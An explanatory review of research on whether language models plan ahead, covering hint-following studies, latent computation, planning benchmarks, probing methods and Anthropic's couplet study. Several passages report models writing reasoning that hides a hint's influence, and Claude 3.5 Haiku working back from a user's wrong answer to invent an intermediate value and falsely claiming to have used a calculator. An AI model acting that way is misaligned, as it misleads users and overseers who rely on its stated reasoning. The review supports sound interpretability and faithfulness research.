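Reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering, mention hints more often than ordinary models do. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that most hints made three reasoning models switch answers 10% to 30% of the time, compared with 1% to 5% from random variation. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, DeepSeek-R1 described its influence in 59% of the switched cases, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's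 ordinary model. But when a user asked "Are you sure?" after an answer, hardly any model wrote that the question had made it switch.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports a larger test of 12 open models, with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer in about 29% of the hinted runs. Their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 70% of those cases, ranging from 40% to 90% across models. The rate was only 36% when the hint was a false claim that the model had chosen that answer in an earlier conversation.

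These rates depend heavily on the method. Classifying the same responses differently gave 83% instead of 70%. Young found a rate of 75% for DeepSeek-R1, but reports that Chen and colleagues found 39% for the same model in 2025, and 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Young's hints were more explicit, which may have made them easier to mention. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also reports unfaithful reasoning on standard benchmarks without planted hints.

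These results suggest that the model sometimes has an answer before it writes its reasoning. Adding the hint changes the steps so that they lead to a different option. If the model found the answer only at the end, its mistakes should be spread over the wrong options instead of clustering on the hinted one. Choosing an answer and then writing steps that lead to it would be backward planning. Sometimes the planning is explicit, as when a Gemini model in Chua and Evans's test wrote "Let's work backward from the professor's answer". When the reasoning never mentions the hint, any such planning is latent, and Lindsey and colleagues traced a case of it inside Claude 3.5 Haiku.

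But the outputs have other explanations. The hinted answer is in the prompt, so the model can attend to it at every step, whereas Claude had to come up with "rabbit" itself. A hint might make each sentence slightly more favourable to one option without the model planning to reach it. Pretraining text contains many arguments in defence of an answer the writer has already given, and a model may be continuing that pattern. A professor's opinion is also evidence, so a model that is unsure of the answer may reasonably give it weight.

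### Answers without written reasoning

Another approach is to forbid written reasoning. A model that must answer immediately cannot write out a plan, so it has to do any reasoning in its hidden states.

*Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* describes tests on 907 mostly easy competition maths problems, in which the model had to reply with only a number. One problem is to count the ways the police can handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs. Most people would write something down to work out the answer, 7 × 5 × 3 × 1 = 105. The table gives the share of problems each model solved, for some of the models tested.

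| Model | Problem stated once | Problem stated five times |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | 9.7% | 10.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20.2% | 22.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 30.2% | 35.3% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 37.0% | 42.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2% | 51.2% |

Within each line of Claude models, newer versions did better than older ones. The measurements don't include the stronger models released after late 2025. Written reasoning still made a large difference. Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of the problems when it had 12,000 tokens to reason first.

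Meaningless text before the answer helped too. When the prompt contained a count from 1 to 300 after the problem, Opus 4.5 solved 51% of the problems, and 300 words of dummy Latin worked just as well. The count gives no information about the problem, so the gain presumably came from computation the model did while processing those tokens. That computation wouldn't help predict the next number in the count, so it looks like pre-caching, though circuit sharing could also explain it. But GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 didn't do significantly better with the extra tokens on a set of arithmetic problems, and Gemini 3 Pro did much worse.

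*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) reports a similar pattern when researchers cut a model's written reasoning short. Models could often give the right answer to simple maths problems before they had finished reasoning, but they rarely could on problems from the AIME, a demanding American school competition. So these models could often solve easy problems through latent computation, but usually needed to write out their reasoning for hard ones.

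These tests measure how many steps a model can carry out internally, and that number limits how elaborate a latent plan could be. They don't require planning in the sense of choosing present words to suit later ones. To answer the octopus problem, a model has to work out the product, but it can do so without knowing what it will write afterwards.

### Planning benchmarks and the sceptical case

Sceptics have focused on problems that can't be solved without working out a sequence of steps. They often use Blocksworld, in which the model has to rearrange stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. Early results were poor. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), neither GPT-3 nor InstructGPT solved any problems with five blocks. GPT-4 failed most of the Blocksworld tests in *PlanBench* (2022), a benchmark for planning and reasoning about change.

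The best ordinary model tested in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) solved 62.6% of 600 problems about stacking three to five blocks. But when the researchers renamed the actions and objects in the same problems, no ordinary model reached 5%. Explaining the new names in the prompt raised GPT-4's score only to 10%. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved every problem in about a quarter of a second on average. Valmeekam and colleagues hold that ordinary language models work by "approximate retrieval", roughly, producing plans that resemble those in their training data.

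They also note that an ordinary model's running time depends on the length of its output, not on the difficulty of the problem. This supports a more general argument that models can't be reasoning in a principled way on hard enough problems. A program that searches for a plan needs more steps for harder problems, but a model that does the same amount of computation for every token can't search for longer, so it must be falling back on familiar patterns.

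The argument is sound for short answers to problems that can grow without limit. But a fixed amount of computation can be enough for a small plan, such as choosing a rhyme before starting a line. The total computation also grows with every token the model reads or writes, as the tests with the count from 1 to 300 illustrate.

Reasoning models use this by writing more when they need to. Valmeekam and colleagues found that o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, solved 97.8% of the ordinary Blocksworld problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. But it solved only 23.6% of the longer problems, whose shortest solutions took at least 20 steps.

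Later models have done much better. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generated 360 new problems in eight domains, some with hundreds of blocks, and tested models on them without tools. GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-4.1 solved 20, GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. The best conventional planner, with a limit of 30 minutes per problem, solved 234. When Corrêa and colleagues replaced all the names with random strings, Gemini still solved 231 and GPT-5 solved 152. Gemini's reasoning showed that it still recognised four of the eight domains, but it solved nearly as many problems as before in the other four.

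The claim that language models can't plan no longer holds for explicit planning. Gemini wrote out strategies such as putting all the blocks on the table before building the required stacks, and sometimes used up its limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens. Its scores don't show whether it also planned latently. GPT-4.1's failures likewise don't show that it never prepares a rhyme, since holding one word in a hidden state is far easier than keeping track of hundreds of moves.

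### How different processes can write the same text

Even unlimited samples of a model's writing can't show whether it chose the end of a line before the beginning. Suppose a model first picks the last word of a line, "rabbit" 60% of the time and "habit" 40%. It then opens with "His" in 90% of the lines that will end in "rabbit" and in 30% of those that will end in "habit". Overall, 66% of its lines open with "His" (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3). Of these, about 82% end in "rabbit" (0.54 ÷ 0.66), compared with about 18% of the other lines. A model that picked the opening first and then the last word, at these rates, would produce the same mix of openings and endings.

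An improviser could open with "His" 66% of the time without first choosing an ending. It would then end the line with "rabbit" 82% of the time if the line began with "His" and 18% of the time if it didn't. It would produce every combination of opening and ending exactly as often as the planner does.

No network could memorise such percentages for every line it might have to write, so a model that writes well in new situations must have learned general rules about which openings suit which endings. Those rules might or might not involve representing the ending first. An experiment like the one in which Anthropic's researchers removed the "rabbit" concept from Claude could distinguish these possibilities. Removing the concept before the line began would make the planner open with "His" less often, but it wouldn't affect the improviser, which wouldn't have represented an ending yet.

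## Studies that read upcoming text from a model's internal state

If a model has picked "rabbit" before it writes "His", its hidden states at the start of the line should contain some trace of the word. Several research groups have looked for such traces by trying to predict a model's upcoming text from its hidden states alone. They have had considerable success, but they disagree with other researchers about whether this is evidence of planning.

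### How to train a probe on text that doesn't exist yet

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model that is about to continue a children's story has already settled on an animal. They collect many story openings, run the model on each one, and save the hidden state at the last token after a chosen layer. Then they let the model write its continuation and note which animal appears. Each opening gives them one pair, a hidden state and an animal. A simple probe turns a hidden state *h* into a probability for each animal by computing

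p = softmax(W*h* + b),

and training adjusts the numbers in W and b until the probabilities fit the pairs. The researchers then test the probe on openings that they held back.

Some openings must be held back from training to test the probe. If a hidden state has 4,096 numbers, a probe that chooses among four animals has 4 × 4,096 + 4 = 16,388 adjustable parameters. With only a few hundred training pairs, it could fit every pair even if the hidden states had nothing to do with animals.

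Even a good score on new openings means little without a baseline. If 60% of the continuations contain a dog, a probe that always predicts "dog" is right 60% of the time, so researchers need to know how well word frequencies alone would do. To check for memorisation, they can give each distinct input a random label and train the probe again. Random labels have no pattern to learn, so a probe that still does well has memorised which label goes with each input.

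The most demanding baseline is a probe that gets only the input text. A story that opens beside a pond will probably mention a frog or a duck later, and a program that counts words such as "pond" could guess this without access to the model. No such baseline is conclusive. If a model always picks its most probable token, the prompt determines the whole continuation, and a powerful enough program could predict it by simulating the model. A hidden state therefore never contains more information about the continuation than the prompt does. A probe can only show that the network has already put this information into a form that is easy to read, and for this comparison the text-only probe and the hidden-state probe should be about equally powerful. None of the three best-known decoding studies used such a baseline.

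### The next few tokens

*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tried to recover, from a single hidden state of GPT-J-6B, what the model would predict up to three tokens beyond the next one. GPT-J-6B is an open model with six billion weights. After "Madison Square Garden is located in", it predicts "New" and then "York", and the study tested whether the hidden state at "in" already contains "York".

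Their simplest method was a linear map trained on 100,000 positions in ordinary text. In the middle of the network, it correctly predicted the token after next about a quarter of the time, only slightly better than the 20.1% achieved using word-pair frequencies alone.

A more elaborate method used GPT-J itself to read the hidden state. Pal and colleagues ran the model again on ten artificial tokens, replaced the hidden state at the last token with the one saved from the original run, and let the model continue. They tuned the artificial tokens so that the second run would reproduce the original predictions. This raised the accuracy to more than 48%. Later tokens were easiest to read from the middle layers, and the next token from the last layer.

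Pal and colleagues measured the 48% only at positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which are presumably easier. When the model gave its next token a probability below 30%, their method got the following token right 26% of the time, compared with 95% when that probability was above 90%. According to the method's formulas, the second run also received the actual tokens in between, so it already had "New" when it had to produce "York". A better baseline would have supplied the same artificial tokens and the same "New" without the saved hidden state.

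The experiment shows that GPT-J's own later layers can turn the saved state into the right words, but the second run had no other source for them. In the original run, later positions could attend directly to "Madison Square Garden" and might never use what was stored at "in". The information may also be mostly breadcrumbs, as Rofin and colleagues concluded for similar guesses.

### The next paragraph

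In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to recover whole upcoming paragraphs from a model's hidden states at paragraph breaks. They used around a million texts that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, an open Meta model with about three billion weights, wrote on request.

They read these states in two ways. In the first, they transplanted the states from every layer into a fresh run whose prompt contained only a paragraph break, and let the model write up to 128 tokens. In the second, they trained a linear map from the hidden states to a vector that a separate program can turn back into text. They then compared the recovered paragraphs with the ones the model had written. The table gives the average similarity in meaning, where 1 is a perfect match, and the share of paragraphs that a grading model judged to be on a related subject or closer.

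| How the paragraph was produced | Similarity | Related subject or closer |
|---|---|---|
| From a blank prompt | 0.20 | 4% |
| From the transplanted hidden states | 0.43 | 43% |
| From the linear map | 0.55 | 76% |
| By the model again, with all the earlier text | 0.82 | 99% |

A blank prompt followed by the first five tokens of the real paragraph gave a similarity of 0.50. The hidden states therefore gave about as much information about the paragraph as its first five tokens, which often reveal its topic.

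Details were much harder to recover. Only 15% of the paragraphs from transplanted states, and 3% of those from the linear map, shared details and some supporting facts with the original, compared with 79% when the model wrote the paragraph again from the full text. In one case, the original paragraph described a 2015 poetry conference in Toronto. The linear map produced a 2019 poetry conference in Cologne, and the transplanted states produced a form letter about a conference, with blanks for the year, place and field.

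The 99% in the last row suggests an ordinary explanation for the matches in subject. The prompt gave the model a title and a list of topics, which nearly fixed the subject of the next paragraph in advance. A hidden state that recorded only what the text was about would do well on this measure, even if the model had prepared nothing for the next paragraph.

Pochinkov and colleagues also tested when the next topic becomes readable in Gemma-2-9B's hidden states. The model wrote pairs of paragraphs on unrelated topics, such as blockchain and then ancient Mayan architecture. They transplanted the hidden states from tokens around the paragraph break and measured how closely the resulting text resembled the second paragraph. Over 20 pairs, the similarity averaged 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. The researchers concluded that the model is relatively myopic and plans a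 paragraph only on reaching it.

The low figure before the break is weaker evidence than it seems, because the method recovers only what a hidden state makes the model write next. In the middle of a sentence about blockchain, that is more about blockchain, so the state might also contain the next topic without the method detecting it. But when the researchers inserted an artificial paragraph break five tokens early, the similarity at that point was 0.45. This fits a model that retrieves the next topic from the instructions when it reaches a break.

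### Properties of a whole answer

Some properties of an answer might be readable before the model has written any of it. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, tested six of them on four open models with seven or eight billion weights, in both pretrained and instruction-tuned versions:

- the length of the answer, for answers of up to 1,000 tokens
- the number of steps in a solution to a maths problem
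- the animal that the model would introduce into a story
- the option it would choose in a multiple-choice question, after explaining its reasoning
- whether its answer to a difficult question would be correct
- whether it would rightly accept or reject a factual claim

Their probes, small neural networks, predicted all six better than chance. They worked better on instruction-tuned models than on pretrained ones. They also did better than chance on data sets they had not been trained on, such as harder maths problems after training on school-level ones. Within a family of models, the probes were more accurate on the larger ones. Dong and colleagues concluded that language models plan at least part of their response as soon as they have read the prompt.

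Chance is a weak baseline for such a strong conclusion, because the question alone gives clues about the answer. "Why are oceans important to the global ecosystem?" calls for a longer answer than a question about a date, a complicated maths problem needs more steps, and a hard medical question is more likely to get a wrong answer. A probe could predict these properties by reading the kind of question from the hidden state, even if the model had not planned any of its answer.

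The data also included hidden states from partly written answers, cut off several tokens before the animal or the chosen option appeared, so the scores don't come only from states at the end of the prompt.

Dong and colleagues argue that their result is more than a correlation. The predictions are poor in the first layers and improve later, which they take to show that the network computes the plan. But the predictions would improve in the same way if the network were only gathering information about the question. At the first layer, the state at the last position contains little more than the last token, which is the same or nearly the same for every prompt in a test. Attention brings in information from the rest of the prompt in later layers.

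Dong and colleagues also asked the models to estimate the length of their own answers. The pretrained models' estimates had almost no correlation with the actual lengths. Most of the instruction-tuned models did only slightly better, and much worse than the probes. The researchers take this to mean that models plan more than they can report. Another possibility is that the probes learned from many examples how long a model's answers to each kind of question tend to be, and the models never represented a length.

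The most direct attempt to read a plan for a whole text gave weak results. Pochinkov and colleagues trained a linear map from the hidden states at the end of the prompt to an outline of the coming response. A grading model judged 54% of the decoded outlines to be on at least a related subject, but only 24% to share even minimal detail with the real outline. For example, the map decoded an outline about *Homo floresiensis*, a small extinct human species, as one about small dinosaurs.

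### Why a readable future need not be a planned one

Hanna and Ameisen object to inferring planning from a probe's success, and their example of the sequence 0, 2, 4, 6 shows why. If the present number is *n*, the number *k* steps later is *n* + 2*k*, so a linear probe that can read *n* can predict the output a hundred steps ahead without error. The probe would easily beat baselines that use word frequencies or shuffled labels, even though the model only has to add two at each step. A probe on the input text would do just as well, so it is an important baseline.

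The dispute is partly about definitions. Pochinkov and colleagues define planning at a given scale as the presence of decodable information about text at that scale before the model generates it. They chose this definition because experiments can test it without assuming a mechanism, and they acknowledge that a complex probe could use correlations to infer plans that aren't there. Their definition is enough for a monitoring program that has to warn of a harmful paragraph before it appears, because the program needs a reliable forecast, whatever produces it. But a claim that a model chooses its words to reach an ending is a claim about causes, and Hanna and Ameisen hold that it needs causal evidence. Dong and colleagues named the causal role of these representations as a primary challenge for later research.

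Hanna and Ameisen took up that challenge for one of the six properties, the animal in the story. They gave models the first sentences of 1,000 children's stories, asked for one more sentence with a new animal, and kept the cases with the four most common animals. On Llama-3-8B, which Dong and colleagues had also used, Hanna and Ameisen's probe scored between 0.6 and 0.7 at every layer except the first, which matched the original finding. Guessing would score about 0.25. The probe scored about 0.6 on two of the Qwen3 models and below 0.5 on the rest.

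Then they used activation patching to test whether the models relied on what the probe had found. They paired each prompt with another that had led to a different animal, and patched in the second prompt's hidden states at the last token in every layer. The second prompt's animal appeared in less than 10% of cases for every model. In more than 70% of cases, the animal didn't change.

They also point out that the words leading up to the animal were generic. One model wrote that "a small, curious fox" ran into the garage, but many other animals can be small and curious. Even if the model had settled on the fox in advance, there was no sign of backward planning, which would mean choosing the earlier words to prepare for the fox.

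This is good evidence that the model doesn't decide on the animal at the last position of the prompt, but it doesn't rule out a plan somewhere else. The first sentence of the story was still in the prompt, so the model could have used the hidden states there, or worked out a suitable animal from that sentence again as it wrote. Hanna and Ameisen also didn't repeat the test for the other five properties. The model may be more likely to plan which multiple-choice option to pick, because the explanation before the answer has to support a particular option.

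### Words that a model has not yet written

A more recent method avoids training on labelled examples. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduces the Jacobian lens and applies it mainly to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The lens measures how a small change to a hidden state affects the network's last hidden state, at the same position and all later ones. For layer ℓ, it averages this effect over positions and 1,000 varied prompts:

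J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t), over all t′ ≥ t.

Multiplying a hidden state by J_ℓ and applying the network's usual output step gives a score for every token. The highest-scoring tokens are those that such a state tends to make the model write, immediately or later. Unlike a probe, the lens has no training examples from which it could learn that ponds go with frogs.

The lens picks up words that the model has yet to write. Given the first line "The soldier marched into the night," the model continued with "Prepared to face the coming fight." The lens already showed "fight" at the start of that second line. When the researchers replaced the component of the hidden states corresponding to "fight" with the one for "light", the line ended in "morning light". Since "morning" comes before the rhyme, the planned word had affected the choice of an earlier one. This is a single example,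 but it meets both conditions that Hanna and Ameisen set for latent planning.

The same experiments show that information readable from a model's internal state does not always predict its text. When the researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a crooked painting, "orange" was the top word in the lens across several layers, but the model never wrote it.

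They also found information that the model used for some tasks but not others. They gave the model passages in Spanish, and "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often whatever the task. Swapping it for "French" made the model name French as the language of the passage, and changed its answer to a question about a famous author in that language from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish.

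A further experiment suggests that much of what a conventional probe picks up has little effect on the model's output. The researchers used questions that require an unstated intermediate fact and built a probe-like direction for that fact from the average hidden states. They split the direction into the part that the lens could express, which accounted for roughly 10% to 15% of its variance, and the rest. Replacing the small part with that of another fact changed the answer to match the new fact in 61% of 90 prompts. Replacing the rest did so in 28%, and in only 6% when they held the small part's coordinates fixed. The model needed these facts immediately, whereas a planned word is for later use, but the same could easily be true of a probe for an upcoming word.

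### The limit that decoding can set

Later positions get information from an earlier one only through its hidden states, so any plan the earlier position passes on must be contained in those states. If the hidden states at the end of a prompt contain the subject of the answer but none of its details, the model can't be following a detailed plan stored there.

A probe only estimates that bound, and the estimate can be too low. When Claude continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke them in about the right place, although the lens showed no numbers. When it was asked for the length of a line, it answered 46, and numbers appeared in the lens at twenty positions. The model had the count in both cases, but the lens could read it only in the second. A plan might also be spread over many positions, so that no single state contains much of it. The poor results for outlines could therefore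 mean that the three-billion-weight model makes no outline, or that it makes one that a linear map can't read.

A probe can succeed even if later positions don't use the information it reads. Ma and Rui could read rhymes at the line break, and Hanna and Ameisen could read the animal in their test, but the positions they read from had little effect on the text.

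## The rhyming-couplet study of Claude 3.5 Haiku

In the poetry section of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues worked in the opposite direction to the probing studies, starting from a word that Claude 3.5 Haiku had already written. They took the "rabbit" at the end of its couplet and traced which of its internal features had contributed to that word. Then they changed those features and observed how the model's writing changed.

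### Tracing a word back through a stand-in model

Single neurons in a language model are hard to interpret because most of them respond to several unrelated things. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of Haiku's MLP layers. It has 30 million features. Only a few are active at any moment, and many correspond to something a person can name, such as a word, a rhyme sound or the state of Texas. A feature that reads the hidden state at one layer can contribute to the output of that layer and of every later one. If *a*ₖ stands for the activations of the features at layer *k*, the transcoder's estimate of the MLP output at layer ℓ is

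ŷ_ℓ = Σₖ W_{k→ℓ} *a*ₖ, over all layers k ≤ ℓ,

where the matrices W hold the learned strength of each contribution.

The estimate is never exact, so for each prompt the researchers add the remaining difference back in as "error nodes", which have no interpretation. The transcoder doesn't replace the attention layers, so the researchers record which positions attend to which in Haiku's own run and treat that pattern as fixed.

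With the attention pattern fixed, each feature's influence on another is its activation multiplied by the weight of the connection between them. If the "rabbit" feature has an activation of 2 and its connection to a later feature has a weight of 0.5, it contributes 1 to that feature. An attribution graph maps the contributions that lead to one output token. The researchers prune weak contributions and manually group features with similar meanings.

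The graph describes the stand-in model, so it only suggests how Haiku itself might work. To test a graph, the researchers push a group of features up or down in Haiku and see what it writes. For example, Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the graph for this answer runs through features for Texas. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, Haiku answered "Sacramento" with a probability of 97%.

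### From "grab it" to "rabbit"

The prompt for the poem was "A rhyming couplet:" followed by the line about the carrot, and Haiku completed it by always taking the most probable token. Important parts of the graph for "rabbit" were on the line break, before the second line began. If Haiku had been improvising, the graph should have shown features for the rhyme and for hungry animals combining at the end of the second line.

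Features at "it", the last word of the first line, activated features for words that rhyme with "it". At the line break, these activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features at the line break then contributed to features at the end of the second line that raise the probability of writing "rabbit". Some features in the full graph also favoured words containing "ab", the sound in "grab". The features for the planned words seem to be the ordinary features for those words rather than special planning features, so the model apparently represents a word it intends to write much as it represents a word it reads.

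The researchers also drew a graph for the mid-line word "like". The same "rabbit" features contributed to it by activating features that usually precede comparisons such as "like a". In the graphs, the planned word affects both the ending and the words that lead up to it, so the couplet shows backward as well as forward planning.

### Changing the planned word

To test the graphs, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed or injected features at the line break in two kinds of experiment. In one, they kept the words "His hunger was like a starving" and looked only at what came next. In the other, they had Haiku write the whole second line 500 times for each intervention. The table gives the most common endings.

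| Change at the line break | Ending after "His hunger was like a starving" | Last word when Haiku wrote the whole line |
|---|---|---|
| None | rabbit 81%, habit 19% | habit 34%, it 34%, rabbit 22% |
| Suppress "rabbit" | habit 95%, rabbit 2% | it 44%, habit 26%, rabbit 2% |
| Suppress "rabbit" and "habit" | crab, it 7%; rat 6% | it 30%, several others 1% each |
| Suppress both and inject "green" | green 17%, gremlin green 14%, rat's green 10% | green 73%, sheen 3% |
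| Suppress the "it" rhyme | jaguar 35%, cobra 21% | blabber 5%, grabber 4% |
| Suppress the "it" rhyme and inject an "ee" rhyme | chimpanzee 42%, flea 10% | glee 14%, see 5% |

The last two rows separate the need to rhyme from the need to make sense. Without the rhyme features, Haiku ended the fixed line with animals that could well be starving but don't rhyme with "grab it". With an "ee" rhyme in place of the original, Haiku chose an animal that fits the new sound.

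The two columns suggest that the "rabbit" features explain less when Haiku writes the whole line. With most of the line fixed, suppressing "rabbit" left "habit" as almost the only option. When Haiku wrote the whole line, the same suppression made "habit" slightly less common, and more lines ended in "it", such as "The rabbit knew he really craved it". A third of the lines ended in "it" without intervention, and about as many did when the researchers suppressed both planned words. Haiku may plan those endings using features that the transcoder didn't learn, or it may not plan them at all.

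The interventions changed the middle of the line as well as its last word. Given only "His hunger was", Haiku normally continued with "like a starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", it wrote "a powerful habit", which calls the hunger a habit instead of comparing it to something. When they injected "green" and let Haiku write the whole line, one result was "freeing it from the garden's green".

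As a control, the researchers repeated the "green" injection at each position in the text in turn, and it raised the probability of "green" only when made at the line break. If the injected vector simply made "green" more likely wherever it was present, it should have worked at least as well near the end of the line. The line break was therefore the planning site for this couplet, and later positions must have used the information stored there.

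Lindsey and colleagues injected the features for "rabbit" and "green" while Haiku completed a random sample of 25 poems. Haiku's line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", Haiku had originally written "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" it wrote about "a lone white rabbit". One example they published as a success ended in "a timid hare", which suggests that the injected feature carried the idea of a rabbit as well as the word.

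The 70% figure measures how often Haiku can write towards a word that someone else has chosen, not how often it chooses one itself. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they looked at, which is better evidence on that point. They suggest that either the transcoder had no features for the planned words in the other half or Haiku doesn't always plan.

### What the couplet does and doesn't establish

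Haiku represented a word several tokens before writing it, and this representation influenced the words in between. That is strong evidence against cognitive myopia, at least for this couplet. The evidence against prediction myopia is weaker. The "rabbit" features at the line break influenced later words, but they might also have helped predict the next one, since a line about a rabbit is more likely to begin with some words than others. The graphs for "like" and "rabbit" don't rule out that the features were breadcrumbs.

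Haiku wasn't trained only on next-token prediction either, so the couplet doesn't show that such training alone teaches a model to plan. In a comment under Anthropic's post about the study, a member of the team argued that next-token prediction gives a model at least some incentive to look ahead. Asked what to call someone who studies the stars, Claude answers "An astronomer", and the commenter reported that it works back from "astronomer" to choose "An". That example isn't in the paper and involves planning only one word ahead.

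Lindsey and colleagues emphasise that Haiku had two endings available and that making one less likely pushed it towards the other. In their view, this shows that Haiku does more than predict its own future output. The presence of two candidates is weak evidence by itself, because any system that links words by sound would bring up both "rabbit" and "habit" after "grab it". Suppressing one candidate also changed the words before the rhyme, which is stronger evidence.

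Joshua Batson, one of the study's authors, said in VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks* that this kind of planning is "probably happening all over the place". The paper makes no such claim and presents the poems as specific examples.

The paper also describes a case in which Haiku, which can plan the end of a line of verse, seems to have assembled a word piece by piece without planning it. A user hid the word "bomb" in the initials of four other words and asked Haiku to put the letters together. In the graph, separate groups of features each favoured some of the letters, and nothing represented the whole word. Haiku wrote "BOMB", and features for harmful requests became strongly active only after it had started to answer. It usually got the first three letters right, but about 10% of the time it would have produced something like "BOMBO".

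### The limits of the graph

The transcoder captures only part of what Haiku computes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those successes. Each graph explains a single output token, and the method doesn't yet work on prompts longer than about a hundred tokens. A couplet is therefore close to an ideal case for this method, and the study couldn't have found a plan for a whole essay.

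The researchers copied the attention pattern from Haiku, so the graphs don't show how that pattern arose. In the poem, information passed from the line break to the end of the next line, but the graph doesn't show why the later position attended to the line break. This could be an important part of the mechanism, because a model has to form a plan and also retrieve it at the right moment.

The transcoder may also reproduce Haiku's outputs through different steps from the ones Haiku uses. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this in a small artificial network whose workings were known in advance. The transcoder replaced a multi-step calculation with a sum of one-step calculations that gave the same results. The usual training penalty on the number of active features can encourage this. The paper also gives preliminary evidence of similar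 discrepancies in real language models. This kind of error is less likely to invent a chain like the one from "it" to "rabbit" than to hide some of its steps, so the real chain may be longer than the one in the graph.

The interventions are the main safeguard against such errors, but they also have limits. When researchers change a feature, they fix its effects on other features up to a chosen layer, so agreement with the graph up to that layer is partly guaranteed. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put most weight on changes in what Haiku writes.

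Suppressing a feature is also a stronger intervention than removing it. In most of the suppression experiments, the researchers set the features to minus ten times their normal strength, which pushes Haiku away from the word. Haiku might then avoid "rabbit" even if it normally relied on the feature only slightly, so an intervention can produce the predicted result for reasons the graph doesn't show. But the graph and the interventions are more convincing together than either is alone, because the researchers drew the graph from Haiku's undisturbed run and it correctly predicted where an intervention would work.

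### Working back from a hinted answer

The same paper traces a second case of backward planning, in arithmetic. A user asked Haiku for floor(5cos(23423)), which is five times the cosine of 23,423, rounded down to a whole number. The user said they had worked it out by hand and got 4, and asked Haiku to check it step by step.

The cosine is about 0.755, and five times that is about 3.78, which rounds down to the correct answer, 3. Haiku can't calculate such a cosine directly. It wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, multiplied by 5 to get 4, and confirmed the user's answer.

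In the attribution graph, the "8" comes from features for the user's "4" and for the coming multiplication by 5, which together activated a feature for 4 divided by 5, or 0.8. Haiku had chosen the intermediate result that would lead to the user's number, but its written reasoning presents the cosine as though Haiku had computed it first.

Before any intervention, Haiku assigned a 67% probability to "8" as the first digit after the decimal point. The researchers then suppressed each group of features in the graph in turn, and each time "8" became much less likely. In three of the five experiments, "4" became the most probable digit, as one might expect if Haiku had copied the user's answer without dividing it.

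They also changed the user's claimed answer. Haiku wrote that the cosine was about 0.2 when the user claimed to have got 1, 0.4 for 2, and 0.6 for 3, so the calculation always gave the user's answer. For comparison, the researchers asked for floor(5 × √0.64), which Haiku can calculate. It wrote 0.8 here too, but the graph ran through features for the square root of 64. Haiku still concluded that the answer was 4 when the user claimed 1, 2 or 3, although in two of the three cases it first wrote, wrongly, that its original calculation had been incorrect.

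With no hint, Haiku claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have, and gave the cosine as −0.8939. The graph showed no sign of a real calculation, so this was probably a guess. Across the three prompts, Haiku wrote an "8" at the same point in its working through three different processes, which would have been hard to distinguish by reading only the text.

This example is clearer than the behavioural tests with hinted answers, because the graph and the interventions connect the hint to a particular wrong step. But the planning is simpler than in the poem, because the target was in the prompt and only a few short steps separated the 0.8 from the final answer. The graph also doesn't show why Haiku attended to the user's answer, which depends on the attention pattern. Lindsey and colleagues describe the example as somewhat artificial, and they knew in advance what they were looking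 for.

### Why outsiders could not repeat the study

Only Anthropic could carry out these experiments, because they require reading Haiku's hidden states, changing them while the model runs, and using the transcoder with its 30 million features. Anthropic hasn't released the weights of its Claude models, so an outsider can give Haiku the same first line but can't check whether "rabbit" features are active at the line break.

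Anthropic later released software for drawing attribution graphs of models with public weights, and Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of language models, hosts a tool for viewing them. Other researchers can use these to apply the method, but to different models. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, describes his attempt as a stress test and not a faithful reproduction. He had to use models with between 0.6 and 2.6 billion weights and public transcoders for which attribution graphs weren't available, so he searched for features in another way.

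Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, call the Claude study qualitative and propose much simpler techniques that don't need a transcoder. Results on open models have been mixed. For instance, *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) reports a single planning site, at the last token of the prompt rather than at the line break. None of these results can show whether Lindsey and colleagues were right about Haiku, because open models may differ from Haiku in whether and how they plan.

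### The same couplet in a newer Claude model

Anthropic returned to the couplet in May 2026 with a larger model, Claude Opus 4.6, and a method that doesn't use a transcoder. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of the model to describe a hidden state in English and another to try to rebuild the hidden state from the description alone. Training rewarded the first copy when the second succeeded, so the description had to contain much of the information in the hidden state. The rebuilt states accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals.

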